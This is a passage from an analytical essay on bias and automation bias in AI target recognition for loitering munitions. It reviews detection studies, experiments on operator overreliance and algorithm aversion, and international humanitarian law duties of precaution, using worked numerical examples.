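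More training examples would probably improve gesture recognition, but they would not enable the software to determine whether a wounded man on the ground is still fighting, or what a person whose arms are hidden behind a wall is trying to do. An operator with a clear picture might not know either. Judging either case requires information from outside the image or more time, as well as a rule for what to do when doubt remains.

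It is even harder to see whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. SIPRI gives the example of men who carry guns to hunt or who fire into the air at a celebration. Software trained to associate groups of armed young men with the enemy could nominate them as targets. Carrying a gun is a *proxy* here, a visible feature used in place of one that can't be seen. Developers need proxies most when the enemy wears no uniform, but proxies are also least reliable then.

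Proxies can also make the tests unreliable. If analysts labelled every armed man in the test images as a fighter, each armed man the software nominated would count as correct, even if he was a hunter. A reported false alarm rate of 2% would then measure the software's agreement with the analysts. In the example of 1,000 people, the 20 lawful targets are known, but a tester who works with recordings from a real war often does not know which people were lawful targets.

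### When the false alarms fall on one group

A test that reports only the average false alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. The 980 people who are not lawful targets might fall into two groups of 490, with a false alarm rate of 1% for the first and 3% for the second. On average, the software would then wrongly nominate 4.9 people from the first group and 14.7 from the second. The total would still be 19.6 and the overall rate 2%, but 75% of the wrong nominations would fall on the second group.

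The 75% depends on the two groups being the same size. If the second group made up a tenth of the 980, a quarter of the wrong nominations would fall on it. Each of its members would still face three times the risk of someone in the first group, so the ratio between the false alarm rates describes the unfairness better than the share of victims.

Equal false alarm rates do not guarantee equal risk, however. If a commander sends munitions only over districts where one ethnic group lives, that group will bear all the false alarms, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Testing the software cannot show whether the commander had a military reason to search there or assumed that the group was hostile.

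### Where bias comes from

SIPRI defines bias in military AI as an unintentional inclination towards or against certain people "in a way that is systemic and unfair", which excludes deliberate discrimination. Blanchard and Bruun had earlier traced such bias to three sources: society, data processing and algorithm development, and use. The later SIPRI work uses the same three.

Society influences the training data before developers work with it. If the news media publish more pictures of dark-skinned than of light-skinned terrorists, software trained on those pictures may more readily identify Black people as threats. Training data may also include too few people with disabilities or members of ethnic minorities. Blanchard and Bruun add that prejudice can affect which systems governments develop and whom they use them against, so a more balanced set of images would solve only part of the problem.

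During **data processing and development**, the people who build the system can introduce bias when they decide which images to use, how to label them, which proxies to adopt and what counts as a good result. In a 2025 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Bruun and Bo describe a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy, although migrant workers may commonly use them. Analysts could use such data to decide where a camera-guided munition should search, even though the munition itself does not examine phone cards. Developers can also introduce bias by optimising for overall accuracy, since good results for a large group can outweigh poor results for a small one.

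A system that performed evenly in tests can become biased in use. A crew may take it to a place where people dress or move differently, or the population may change during the war. SIPRI cites an increase in the share of people with disabilities from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during conflict. Software trained on pre-war data would then have to classify far more people on crutches or in wheelchairs than its developers had planned for. Some systems also learn from their users' responses and could reproduce a user's prejudices. An expendable munition probably does not learn this way during a single flight, but developers could train the next version on the results of earlier strikes.

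These sources lead to two kinds of harm. In a *misidentification*, the system takes a civilian for a lawful target. In a *failure to identify*, it does not detect a civilian who is present, so the attacker underestimates the harm a strike will cause. Bias of either kind may be relevant to whether a strike was lawful, but the two require different tests.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has concentrated on gender, publishing Chandler's *Does Military AI Have Gender?* in 2021 and a factsheet by Mohan and Cho on gender and lethal autonomous weapons in 2024. Blanchard and Bruun cite Chandler's work to show that data sets can include too few or too many people from a particular population. They cite the factsheet when they observe that states rarely discussed bias in depth and left it out of the outcome documents of their meetings. The CCW expert group did address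 bias in its later draft.

Gender can affect both kinds of error. SIPRI warns that developers may use the male body as the standard when they assess weapon injuries, and so could misjudge the harm to women. It also says that software trained only on images of male fighters might miss female fighters. SIPRI sets this case aside because missing a lawful target poses no humanitarian risk. But the same training could teach the software to treat being male as evidence of being a fighter, and then more of the civilians mistaken for fighters would be men.

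Reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel has used to mark suspected militants in Gaza, suggest how this might work in practice, although Lavender recommends targets and is not a munition. *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (Acheson, 2025) cites investigative reporting that found human supervision amounted to checking whether the selected person was male. Such a check would remove women nominated by mistake, but not men. Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will and opposes all military AI, also warns that someone could deliberately program a weapon to look for markers of identity. More representative training data would not prevent that and might make the weapon better at it.

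### Measured gaps in detecting people

Most published measurements come from civilian research, especially on self-driving cars. Researchers take street images in which someone has marked every pedestrian, run a detector on the images and count how many pedestrians it misses in each group.

Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four collections. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians as children or adults and as male or female, and one collection already had labels for skin tone. The table shows the average share of pedestrians the detectors missed.

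| Group | All images | Night images |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 43.89% | 63.20% |
| Adults | 23.75% | 37.72% |
| Women and girls | 21.52% | 36.57% |
| Men and boys | 20.32% | 33.20% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.71% | 44.01% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.15% | 47.17% |

The gap by age is by far the largest. All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) found the same for all 24 detectors it tested on a different set of images. Li and colleagues think size may explain much of this gap, because children take up fewer pixels and small objects are hard to detect. The night-time figure for children is less certain than the others, because the only image collection taken entirely at night contained just 68 children.

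The difference in miss rates between men and women was small and not statistically significant across all images, and it almost disappeared in daylight. But at night all eight detectors missed women more often than men, six of them significantly so. Testing only on daylight images would not have revealed this disparity.

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, found that detectors performed worse for pedestrians with darker skin, and that neither time of day nor obstructed views explained the gap. Li and colleagues later used images from the same American collection and found no significant gap on average, though three of their eight detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. The result seems to depend on the detector, so the older finding is weak evidence about any particular system used today.

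More recent work mostly supports this view. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested YOLO11, a general-purpose detector, and found generally small differences by perceived gender, ethnicity and skin tone, with somewhat better detection of people with darker skin. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a study of bad weather, also found better results for darker skin on every measure except the scores given to correct detections, which were higher for lighter-skinned people. If a system discards detections that score below a threshold, raising the threshold could therefore cause it to miss more darker-skinned people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in poor light, so the question remains open.

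*WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reviews earlier work on face detection and concludes that dark-skinned people tend to be at a disadvantage across all the studies, while results for women conflict. These findings are a poor guide to software that detects whole bodies from the air.

In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests, the detectors also had more trouble with people who stood with their legs together, kept their arms straight or were seen from the side. Covering the lower body reduced detection more than covering the head or upper body. The tests did not include wheelchair users or people in long robes, but the results suggest that testers should include both.

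#### Thermal images

Many people expect thermal cameras to reduce bias because they register heat rather than skin colour, and this is plausible for bias linked to skin tone. *The Use of AI for Thermal Emotion Recognition* (2020) suggested that thermal images might minimise racial, ethnic and possibly gender bias compared with ordinary colour images, but this was a hope about reading emotions, not a measured result about finding people.

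Thermal images also have less detail, which can make unusual shapes harder to learn. For *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*, Ni, Kühnel and Jiang (2025) collected 11,196 thermal images at a road junction to help traffic lights give some pedestrians more time. They set out to record people with wheelchairs, crutches and other aids, but such people were still much rarer in the images than other pedestrians. The researchers warn that a detector may therefore learn to recognise people with these aids poorly.

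A field test by the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), reported in *Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Detection and Volumetric Data* (2025), had more encouraging results for wheelchair users. Members of the research team repeatedly used two crossings while roadside thermal sensors counted them. The sensors detected a wheelchair user 70 of 72 times and a heavily clothed adult 71 of 72 times. They detected an adult in ordinary clothing all 35 times at night but only 27 of 36 times by day. These sensors relied on the size of a heat signature, so the results do not show that a classifier trained on thermal images would do equally well. They also detected a child-sized dummy 71 of 72 times, but the team had fitted it with heating pads, so this is weak evidence about real children.

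The sensors did much worse with groups. When adults crossed in groups of three, the sensors counted only 102 of 216 people. In a pilot test with three people shoulder to shoulder, they counted nobody. If a munition's software counted bystanders in a similar way, it could miss half of them in a crowd.

### Why a missed pedestrian is a different error

A pedestrian detector is meant to find every person, so its dangerous error is missing someone. Software that nominates fighters as targets has to distinguish them from other people, and its most direct danger to civilians is a false alarm, in which it classifies a civilian as a fighter. A low miss rate does not imply a low false alarm rate, and the group that a detector misses most often may not be the group it most often mistakes for fighters.

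The road-safety studies did not measure false alarms by group. Khoshkdahan and colleagues explain that a false alarm in their test occurs where there is no actual person, so it has no age, sex or skin tone. Unlike a post mistaken for a pedestrian, a farmer whom a munition mistakes for a fighter does belong to a group. Li and colleagues left out false alarms because they had labelled only pedestrians who were large enough and clearly visible, so some apparent false alarms could have been real people without a label.

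The age gap in detection could protect children or endanger them, depending on how the software is used. If software must detect a person before classifying them as a fighter, a child it misses is less likely to become a target. But if an operator relies on the same software to show who is standing near a rocket launcher, a missed child is in greater danger. The road-safety results are more relevant to the second use, where missing a child is what SIPRI calls a failure to identify.

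Even there, the figures do not apply directly to munitions. Cameras on cars photograph people from street level in European and American cities, whereas a munition's camera films them from above, often from farther away. Adults, too, may then occupy only a few pixels, and it is hard to guess whether the gap between adults and children would shrink or grow.

Face recognition provides some evidence about false alarms. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a 2019 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which the rate of false positives, where software matches a face to the wrong person, differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude. Such an error resembles mistaking a civilian for a fighter more closely than missing a pedestrian does, but comparing two faces is still a different task from judging from the air whether someone is fighting.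 The finding makes large gaps between groups credible in principle, but it cannot be used to estimate their size for a munition.

None of these studies tested a fielded munition, and the loitering munitions SIPRI considered were hypothetical. Armed forces or manufacturers may have tested munitions now in use for differences in error rates between groups of people without publishing the results.

A tester would need about 770 civilians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false alarm rates of 1% and 3% at the usual 5% significance level. The 490 in the example would be too few, and a review of a dozen strikes would be far too few. The tester would also have to know who was a civilian, use the threshold that crews use in combat and repeat the test at night.

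Such a test requires data about the people who live where the weapon will be used. Bruun and Bo point out that collecting more representative data can mean more surveillance of local populations and less privacy for them. An army may have to record who belongs to an ethnic minority before it can show that its munition does not single out that minority, and those records could help anyone who wanted to target its members.

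## Automation bias: why operators approve wrong targets

In the example of 1,000 people, the software nominates 19 lawful targets and, on average, 19.6 people who are not lawful targets. An operator who reviews each nomination, approves all 19 correct ones and rejects 80% of the wrong ones still approves about four wrong ones, so 83% of the approved strikes are against lawful targets. If the operator rejects only 20% of the wrong nominations, they approve about 16 of them and the share falls to 55%, little better than the 49% without any review.

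The table sets those two operators beside three others, again with invented rates.

| What the operator does | Correct nominations approved | Wrong nominations approved | Approved strikes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
| Rejects 20% of the wrong nominations | 19 | 15.7 | 55% |
| Rejects 80% of the wrong nominations | 19 | 3.9 | 83% |
| Rejects 80% of the wrong and 40% of the correct nominations | 11.4 | 3.9 | 74% |
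| Rejects half of all nominations at random | 9.5 | 9.8 | 49% |

The operator who rejects nominations at random spares about ten people who are not lawful targets, but the proportion of strikes that are wrong stays the same. If the commander then sends more munitions after the lawful targets that escaped, the number of wrong strikes goes back up. General caution is therefore not enough, and the operator has to reject wrong nominations at a higher rate than correct ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or lack of output without enough checking, makes this less likely.

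### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

An operator makes an *error of commission* by acting on wrong advice. For example, the software draws a box around a man with a shovel and labels him a fighter, and the operator approves the strike even though the shovel is visible on the screen.

In an *error of omission*, the operator misses something because the software did not flag it. The software may correctly mark a rocket launcher but draw no box around the child behind it, and the operator concludes that nobody is there. A strike on the correct target can then kill civilians.

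Experiments in flight simulators have produced both errors. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) summarises work in which participants with very good but imperfect automation tended to make more mistakes. They missed problems the automation did not point out, and they followed it even when their training suggested the aircraft was at risk. The experiments on military targets described below mostly measure errors of commission, so much less is known about how often an operator would overlook the child.

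### Why operators stop checking

People use automation partly to free their attention for other things. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that military users will hand technical details to AI and spend more time on larger questions, such as compliance with IHL. But the legality of a strike may depend on a detail, such as whether a man is holding a shovel or a rifle.

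People also pay less attention to each event when several happen at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed people recordings of search-and-rescue missions with several small drones. When one drone reported an event, more than 80% of the crowd workers in the study checked its video or said they wanted to. When two drones reported events at the same time, only about 20% said they had looked at both videos.

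Trust is another cause, and it is often reasonable. An operator who has seen the software identify 50 launchers correctly has some reason to expect the next identification to be correct, and checking takes time. People also defer more when they doubt themselves. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment on aircraft identification in which respondents who got every practice question wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

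Responsibility can become diffused when several people and a machine contribute to one decision. The engineers assume that an operator will catch the software's mistakes, the operator assumes that the engineers tested the software, and both assume that an intelligence officer had good reasons for choosing the search area. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang list the shifting of moral responsibility to the machine among the known problems of systems that people only supervise. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments below provide little direct evidence for it because they test individuals, not crews.

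Time pressure makes checking harder. The most frequent complaint in the small-drone study was that things happened too fast. Horowitz and Kahn found that respondents changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed seven seconds instead of ten but also hid more of the aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. The increase was about four points when the advice came from a human analyst, which suggests that people under pressure rely more on any advice, not only advice from machines.

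Fatigue may matter too, since crews often work at night. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that tired participants became more confident in false detections. Automatic target cues did not improve their performance, even at times of day when they were alert.

### Why a better machine may get less scrutiny

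The more accurate a machine is, the less often its operator sees it fail. The operator learns that checking rarely changes anything and checks less, so the rare errors become harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This comparison involves consistency as well as accuracy, so it does not show that every improvement in a machine makes its operators less careful.

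Better software can lead to more wrong approvals if the operator becomes much less careful. In the example, with a false alarm rate of 2%, an operator who rejects 80% of the wrong nominations approves 3.9 of them. If engineers halve the rate to 1%, and the operator, impressed by the improvement, now rejects only 20%, the software makes 9.8 wrong nominations and the operator approves 7.8, twice as many as before. If the engineers cut the rate to 0.2%, however, an operator who rejects only 20% would approve 1.6.

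If better software makes operators less vigilant, so that they catch only 20% of false alarms instead of 80%, it reduces wrong strikes only if it cuts false alarms by more than three quarters. The drop assumed here is deliberately steep, and nobody has measured how quickly the vigilance of loitering-munition crews declines. Better software could well reduce mistakes overall while making the operator less useful as a safeguard.

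The larger danger comes when conditions change. If a crew used the software with the 0.2% rate over a trench line where 200 of every 1,000 people were lawful targets, about one nomination in 120 would be wrong, so the crew might see no error for weeks. Over a town with one lawful target per 1,000 people, about two in three nominations would be wrong. The boxes on the screen would look the same, and the crew would arrive already trusting the software because of how it performed over the trench line.

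Frequent errors don't solve the problem either. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) explains that designers of software that looks for underwater mines accept many false alarms to miss fewer mines. These false alarms may lead operators to trust and use the software less. An operator who has dismissed 30 false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real mine.

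### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known military case of automation bias involves the Patriot, a system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Early in the Iraq War in 2003, American crews using it destroyed two friendly aircraft, including a British Royal Air Force Tornado. Three people died, according to Horowitz and Kahn.

In both incidents, human operators made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from automated radar systems. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Army investigators found that automation bias was widespread among Patriot units, which had a culture of "trusting the system without question". Army researchers later wrote that the operators had in essence ceded control to the machine.

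In Horowitz and Kahn's account, the Patriot's automated tracking failed, as did its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Human mistakes then combined with these failures, and established practice favoured the automated settings. A soldier who uses the same setting as the rest of the unit may not have personally judged the machine reliable. In that case, the cause lies partly in habits and instructions that were already in place.

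Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction for newer systems. They attribute errors to senior commanders, not to the operator's bias, if standard procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They think early reports that users of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong, and that its use instead reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. If so, a more alert operator would have made little difference, because commanders had already decided how much error to tolerate.

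The Patriot case shows that a person with full authority to refuse can still approve a wrong target, but not how often this happens, because a crew that correctly ignores a false alarm causes no accident to investigate. A Patriot crew that hesitates may also be hit by the missile it failed to stop, whereas the crew of a loitering munition can often have it circle and look again. That crew still faces some time pressure if a targeted launcher is about to drive away or the munition is running out of power.

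### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

Experiments can measure how often people follow wrong advice, because the researchers know the right answer. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary.

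After five practice rounds with feedback, each respondent identified ten aircraft under time pressure. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the respondent could change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them, and whether its advice was right.

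People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge produces too much confidence. They suggest that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it more appropriately.

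These percentages count every change of answer, whether the AI corrected a mistake or caused one, so they do not measure automation bias directly. A further analysis gives the interpretation some support. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that improved the answer rose from about half to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

The respondents were also members of the public, not soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little for such a simple task. They and Samotin later tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

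The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where respondents could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. Roughly half of those rounds contained correct advice, so these rates understate how often respondents switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. When Kahn and colleagues included only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as AI background and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

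The gap may be wider. Both pairs of figures seem to include rounds in which the AI gave the same wrong answer as the respondent, who then had no reason to change it. The cadets had answered 77% of the practice questions correctly, compared with 52% for the public, so the AI probably contradicted a correct answer more often for the cadets.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it had not, while the public's rates were nearly the same (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' response is encouraging, because operators should rely more on a system that has been shown to work. But the cadets knew about the testing only from what the researchers told them, and the advice was just as likely to be wrong either way. An army could therefore increase operators'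 reliance on a system by overstating how well it had been tested.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, but they do not claim to have proved it. People who apply and are admitted to West Point differ from other students in many ways. The public also took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI advice familiar to millions, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed it. Students in an introductory international relations course may also respond differently from a tired sergeant near the front.

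In both experiments, respondents committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The operator of a munition with recognition software may see the software's box and label first and have no independent judgment to compare with them. The experiments were therefore an easier test than many real strikes, and the cadets' 8.3% is a poor estimate of how many wrong nominations a crew would approve.

### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

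People deferred much more in a harder task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to imagine directing drone strikes and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

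The robot's advice was random, and it disagreed with participants half the time whether or not they were right. Holbrook and colleagues ran the task with 135 people who met the robot in person or on a screen, and then with 423 people online.

| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
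| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, following the robot left participants less accurate than a coin toss. People changed their identification in 67.9% of cases when a humanlike robot disagreed, and almost as often (65.1%) when a plain machine displayed its opinion as text. The deference therefore did not depend on a face or a voice, which a munition's control screen lacks.

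The robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes, but they still rated its ability at the task above their own, at 3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale. Given that belief, a participant who was only about half sure had some reason to follow the robot. The belief was mistaken, and participants had little chance to correct it because they never learned which of their answers were right. Operators sometimes face the same problem, since they may never find out who was inside a vehicle they destroyed.

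Participants still showed some caution. They were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies, so the robot's disagreement was less likely to lead them to strike than to lead them not to. This difference would protect civilians if it held in combat.

The task tested memory of a symbol that had disappeared, and Holbrook and colleagues say it does not resemble real military procedures. An operator with a live picture can often check the advice by looking again, so the experiment is better evidence about situations in which checking is impossible, such as when the video is grainy or an object has gone under the trees.

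### Explanations that people believed

If operators approve wrong targets because they do not understand the machine, an obvious response is to have it display explanations of its behavior. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang examined this approach using roughly 90-second recordings of search-and-rescue drones. The interface displayed a drone's detections and its response to them, such as following a person. In some recordings, the drone was wrong.

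Researchers asked 78 crowd workers to watch one of five recordings each, and seven people with drone expertise to watch all five. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experts accepted that a person was there. The crowd workers who watched this recording correctly answered only 23% of questions about the state of the mission, compared with 62.5% for a recording in which a drone correctly recognised mist.

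In two recordings with a pair of simultaneous events, one of them false, fewer crowd workers understood both drones' actions when the explanations were detailed (48%) than when they were brief (64%). Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, because people tended to believe them whether or not they were true.

That conclusion is stronger than the study's design allows. Every recording included some explanation, so there was no comparison group without one. The recordings also differed in other ways, and there were only about 16 crowd workers per recording on average. The study does show that a confident explanation can lead even experienced people to see a person who isn't there. In the search for a missing hiker, this mistake wastes a few minutes, but an operator of an armed munition could similarly see a fighter who isn't there.

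### When operators reject correct advice

People can also trust machines too little. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. In experiments that Horowitz and colleagues cite, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made mistakes.

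The largest recent military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found aversion to an AI's advice rather than automation bias. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a detailed replica of an AI system that helps soldiers with targeting. They found strong evidence of aversion, especially where a strike threatened high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's advice reduced the aversion.

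In a 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of the study's researchers says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The researcher objects that people repeat claims about automation bias in targeting without evidence, and that these claims risk becoming conventional wisdom. This is a fair criticism of much of the debate. A study of two thousand soldiers using a replica of a real system is more relevant to military targeting than a study of students trying to remember a symbol.

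But operators can approve fewer of a machine's recommendations without getting better at catching its mistakes. An operator who rejects half of all nominations at random looks strongly averse to algorithms, yet the share of wrong targets among those approved stays the same on average. To tell useful scepticism from blanket distrust, researchers have to compare how often soldiers approve correct and incorrect recommendations. The finding about explanations is ambiguous in the same way, because features that make soldiers more willing to accept good advice could also make them more willing to accept bad advice, as happened with the small drones.

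Kahn and colleagues also report high rates of aversion, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures probably overstate aversion, because they count every round in which the AI was right and the respondent did not change their answer, and many respondents had probably given the right answer already. The rates are apparently shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice. Since the AI was right only about half of the time, taking them literally would mean that people ignored nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

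Requiring operators always to distrust the machine would not prevent every wrong decision, because people can also die when operators reject correct information. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of its own wrong judgement. In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was right to doubt an automated warning of five American missiles. He reported it as a malfunction, although the system had given the warning its highest level of confidence.

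The same operator can trust an algorithm too much in some cases and too little in others. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reviews five earlier experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person's face. Help from an algorithm with more than 90.5% accuracy improved their results, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. They overturned some of its correct decisions and missed some of its errors.

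Adding an operator to a munition therefore does not guarantee better decisions than the software would make alone. That is not a reason in itself to remove the operator, because one kind of error is more serious than the other. A launcher that the operator wrongly rejects can often be struck later by another munition, but the death of a civilian after a wrong approval cannot be undone. In the example, the operator who rejects 40% of the correct nominations makes more than seven extra mistakes about lawful targets but also prevents nearly 16 wrong strikes. A measure of overall accuracy would give all these mistakes the same weight.

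People may not defer to a machine any more than to another person. When the adviser had undergone extensive testing, Horowitz and Kahn's respondents changed their answers more often for a human than for an AI. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant, then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a fictional war. The study found no difference between the robot and human assistants.

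The assistant advised the cadets to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians to save soldiers. About 48% of the cadets moved towards that option, and the share was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot or a human. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had moved changed their answer again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so this was not automation bias in the strict sense, and some cadets may have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again. Still, replacing the software with a human analyst might not make an operator more independent.

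### An operator's check on discriminatory errors

An operator can prevent most wrong strikes and still leave one group at greater risk than another. In the earlier version of the example with two equal groups, the software wrongly nominated 4.9 people from one group and 14.7 from the other. If the operator rejects 80% of the wrong nominations in both groups, about one person from the first group and three from the second remain. A member of the second group still faces three times the risk of a wrong strike that a member of the first group does.

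The disparity grows if the operator more readily believes the software about one group. Suppose the operator rejects 80% of the wrong nominations in the first group but only 60% in the second, perhaps because the crew already suspects men from that group. The operator then approves about one wrong target in the first group and six in the second.

Working with biased software may make operators biased themselves. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images with help from an AI that made systematic errors. After the researchers removed the AI, participants kept making the same errors and extended them to ambiguous images. The task did not involve weapons, but if operators learn from their software in the same way, they could keep repeating a biased classifier's errors when approving strikes, even after the army replaces it with a fairer one.

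## When a mistaken strike breaks the law, and who answers for it

Under international humanitarian law, whether a strike that kills a civilian by mistake is unlawful depends largely on what the attackers knew, what they could have found out, and what they did about it. An operator's approval does not make a strike lawful.

### Four seconds over a town

In an invented case, a munition circles over the edge of a town where the enemy fights without uniforms. Its software draws a box around a man and labels him a fighter. The operator looks at the screen for four seconds and approves the strike, which kills the man, a farmer carrying a shovel. The munition had 20 minutes of flying time left, no soldiers were in danger, and one more circle would have given the operator a clear view of the shovel.

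The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a crew with plenty of time has to do more than a crew under fire. Lawyers usually ask what a "reasonable commander" would have done, which leaves soldiers a significant margin of judgement, according to *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*. Even with that margin, the operator very probably breached the duty, because circling once more would have had almost no drawback. If the man had seemed about to fire a rocket at a patrol, the operator might have had only four seconds, and the same mistake could have been lawful.

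Pressing the approval button does not verify the target. SIPRI leaves open how much corroborating information a user needs. But if users act on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias or checking further, SIPRI regards this as breaching the duty to take precautions, rather than the principle of distinction. The farmer's death could therefore be unlawful even though the operator meant to hit a fighter.

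Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about that person's status, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough. An operator whose screen showed a box and the word "fighter" may have felt no doubt. If only the doubt an operator actually felt counted, however, a careless operator would be freer to strike than a careful one. A more sensible test is whether a reasonable person with the same information would have doubted. Even a careful operator cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one if the software does not display the score on which its nomination was based.

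The attackers must also be able to **direct the weapon and limit its effects**. A camera-guided munition can hit one chosen man, so this strike had a specific target, although the wrong one. It is less clear how often software must be wrong before the weapon itself counts as indiscriminate. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would be enough and finds no agreement.

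A single figure probably wouldn't work, because the software's error rate depends on where it is used. In the earlier example, about one nomination in 120 was wrong over the trench line, compared with about two in three over the town. A force could lawfully use that software over the trench line and still commit an indiscriminate attack by using it over the town without an effective check.

Finally, attackers must **cancel or suspend** an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Suppose the shovel comes into view during the dive. An operator who sees it and can still call off the attack must do so. If the radio link has failed, the operator cannot stop the munition, and the question is then whether the commander should have sent one that completes its attack without a link. An operator who has looked away might argue that nothing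 became apparent, but that is hard to reconcile with the duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

### What the commander knew

The commander's legal responsibility depends on what he knew about the software's errors. The farmer's death is the same in every case in the table, and only the commander's knowledge differs.

| What the commander knew | Duty to take precautions | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
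| Sound tests in similar towns had found one wrong nomination in 120 | Probably no breach by the commander, though the operator should still have looked again | Honest and reasonable mistake |
| The figure of one in 120 came from a trench line, and he did not ask about towns | Probably a breach | Honest but unreasonable mistake, probably negligent |
| Tests had predicted two wrong nominations in three over this town, and he still told operators to approve within seconds | A breach, and probably an indiscriminate attack | Probably reckless |

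The commander who relied on the trench-line figure did not mean to harm civilians, but SIPRI notes that negligently failing to take reasonable precautions may be enough for a violation. A commander who suspected a problem and avoided reading the test report would be somewhere between negligence and recklessness, depending on how much he suspected.

The commander who had read the prediction that two in three nominations would be wrong could not have known that this particular man was a farmer. But if his operators approved ten such nominations without a real check, and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were right would be about one in 59,000. He would have known almost for certain that his orders would kill people who were not lawful targets.

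### When the errors fall on one group

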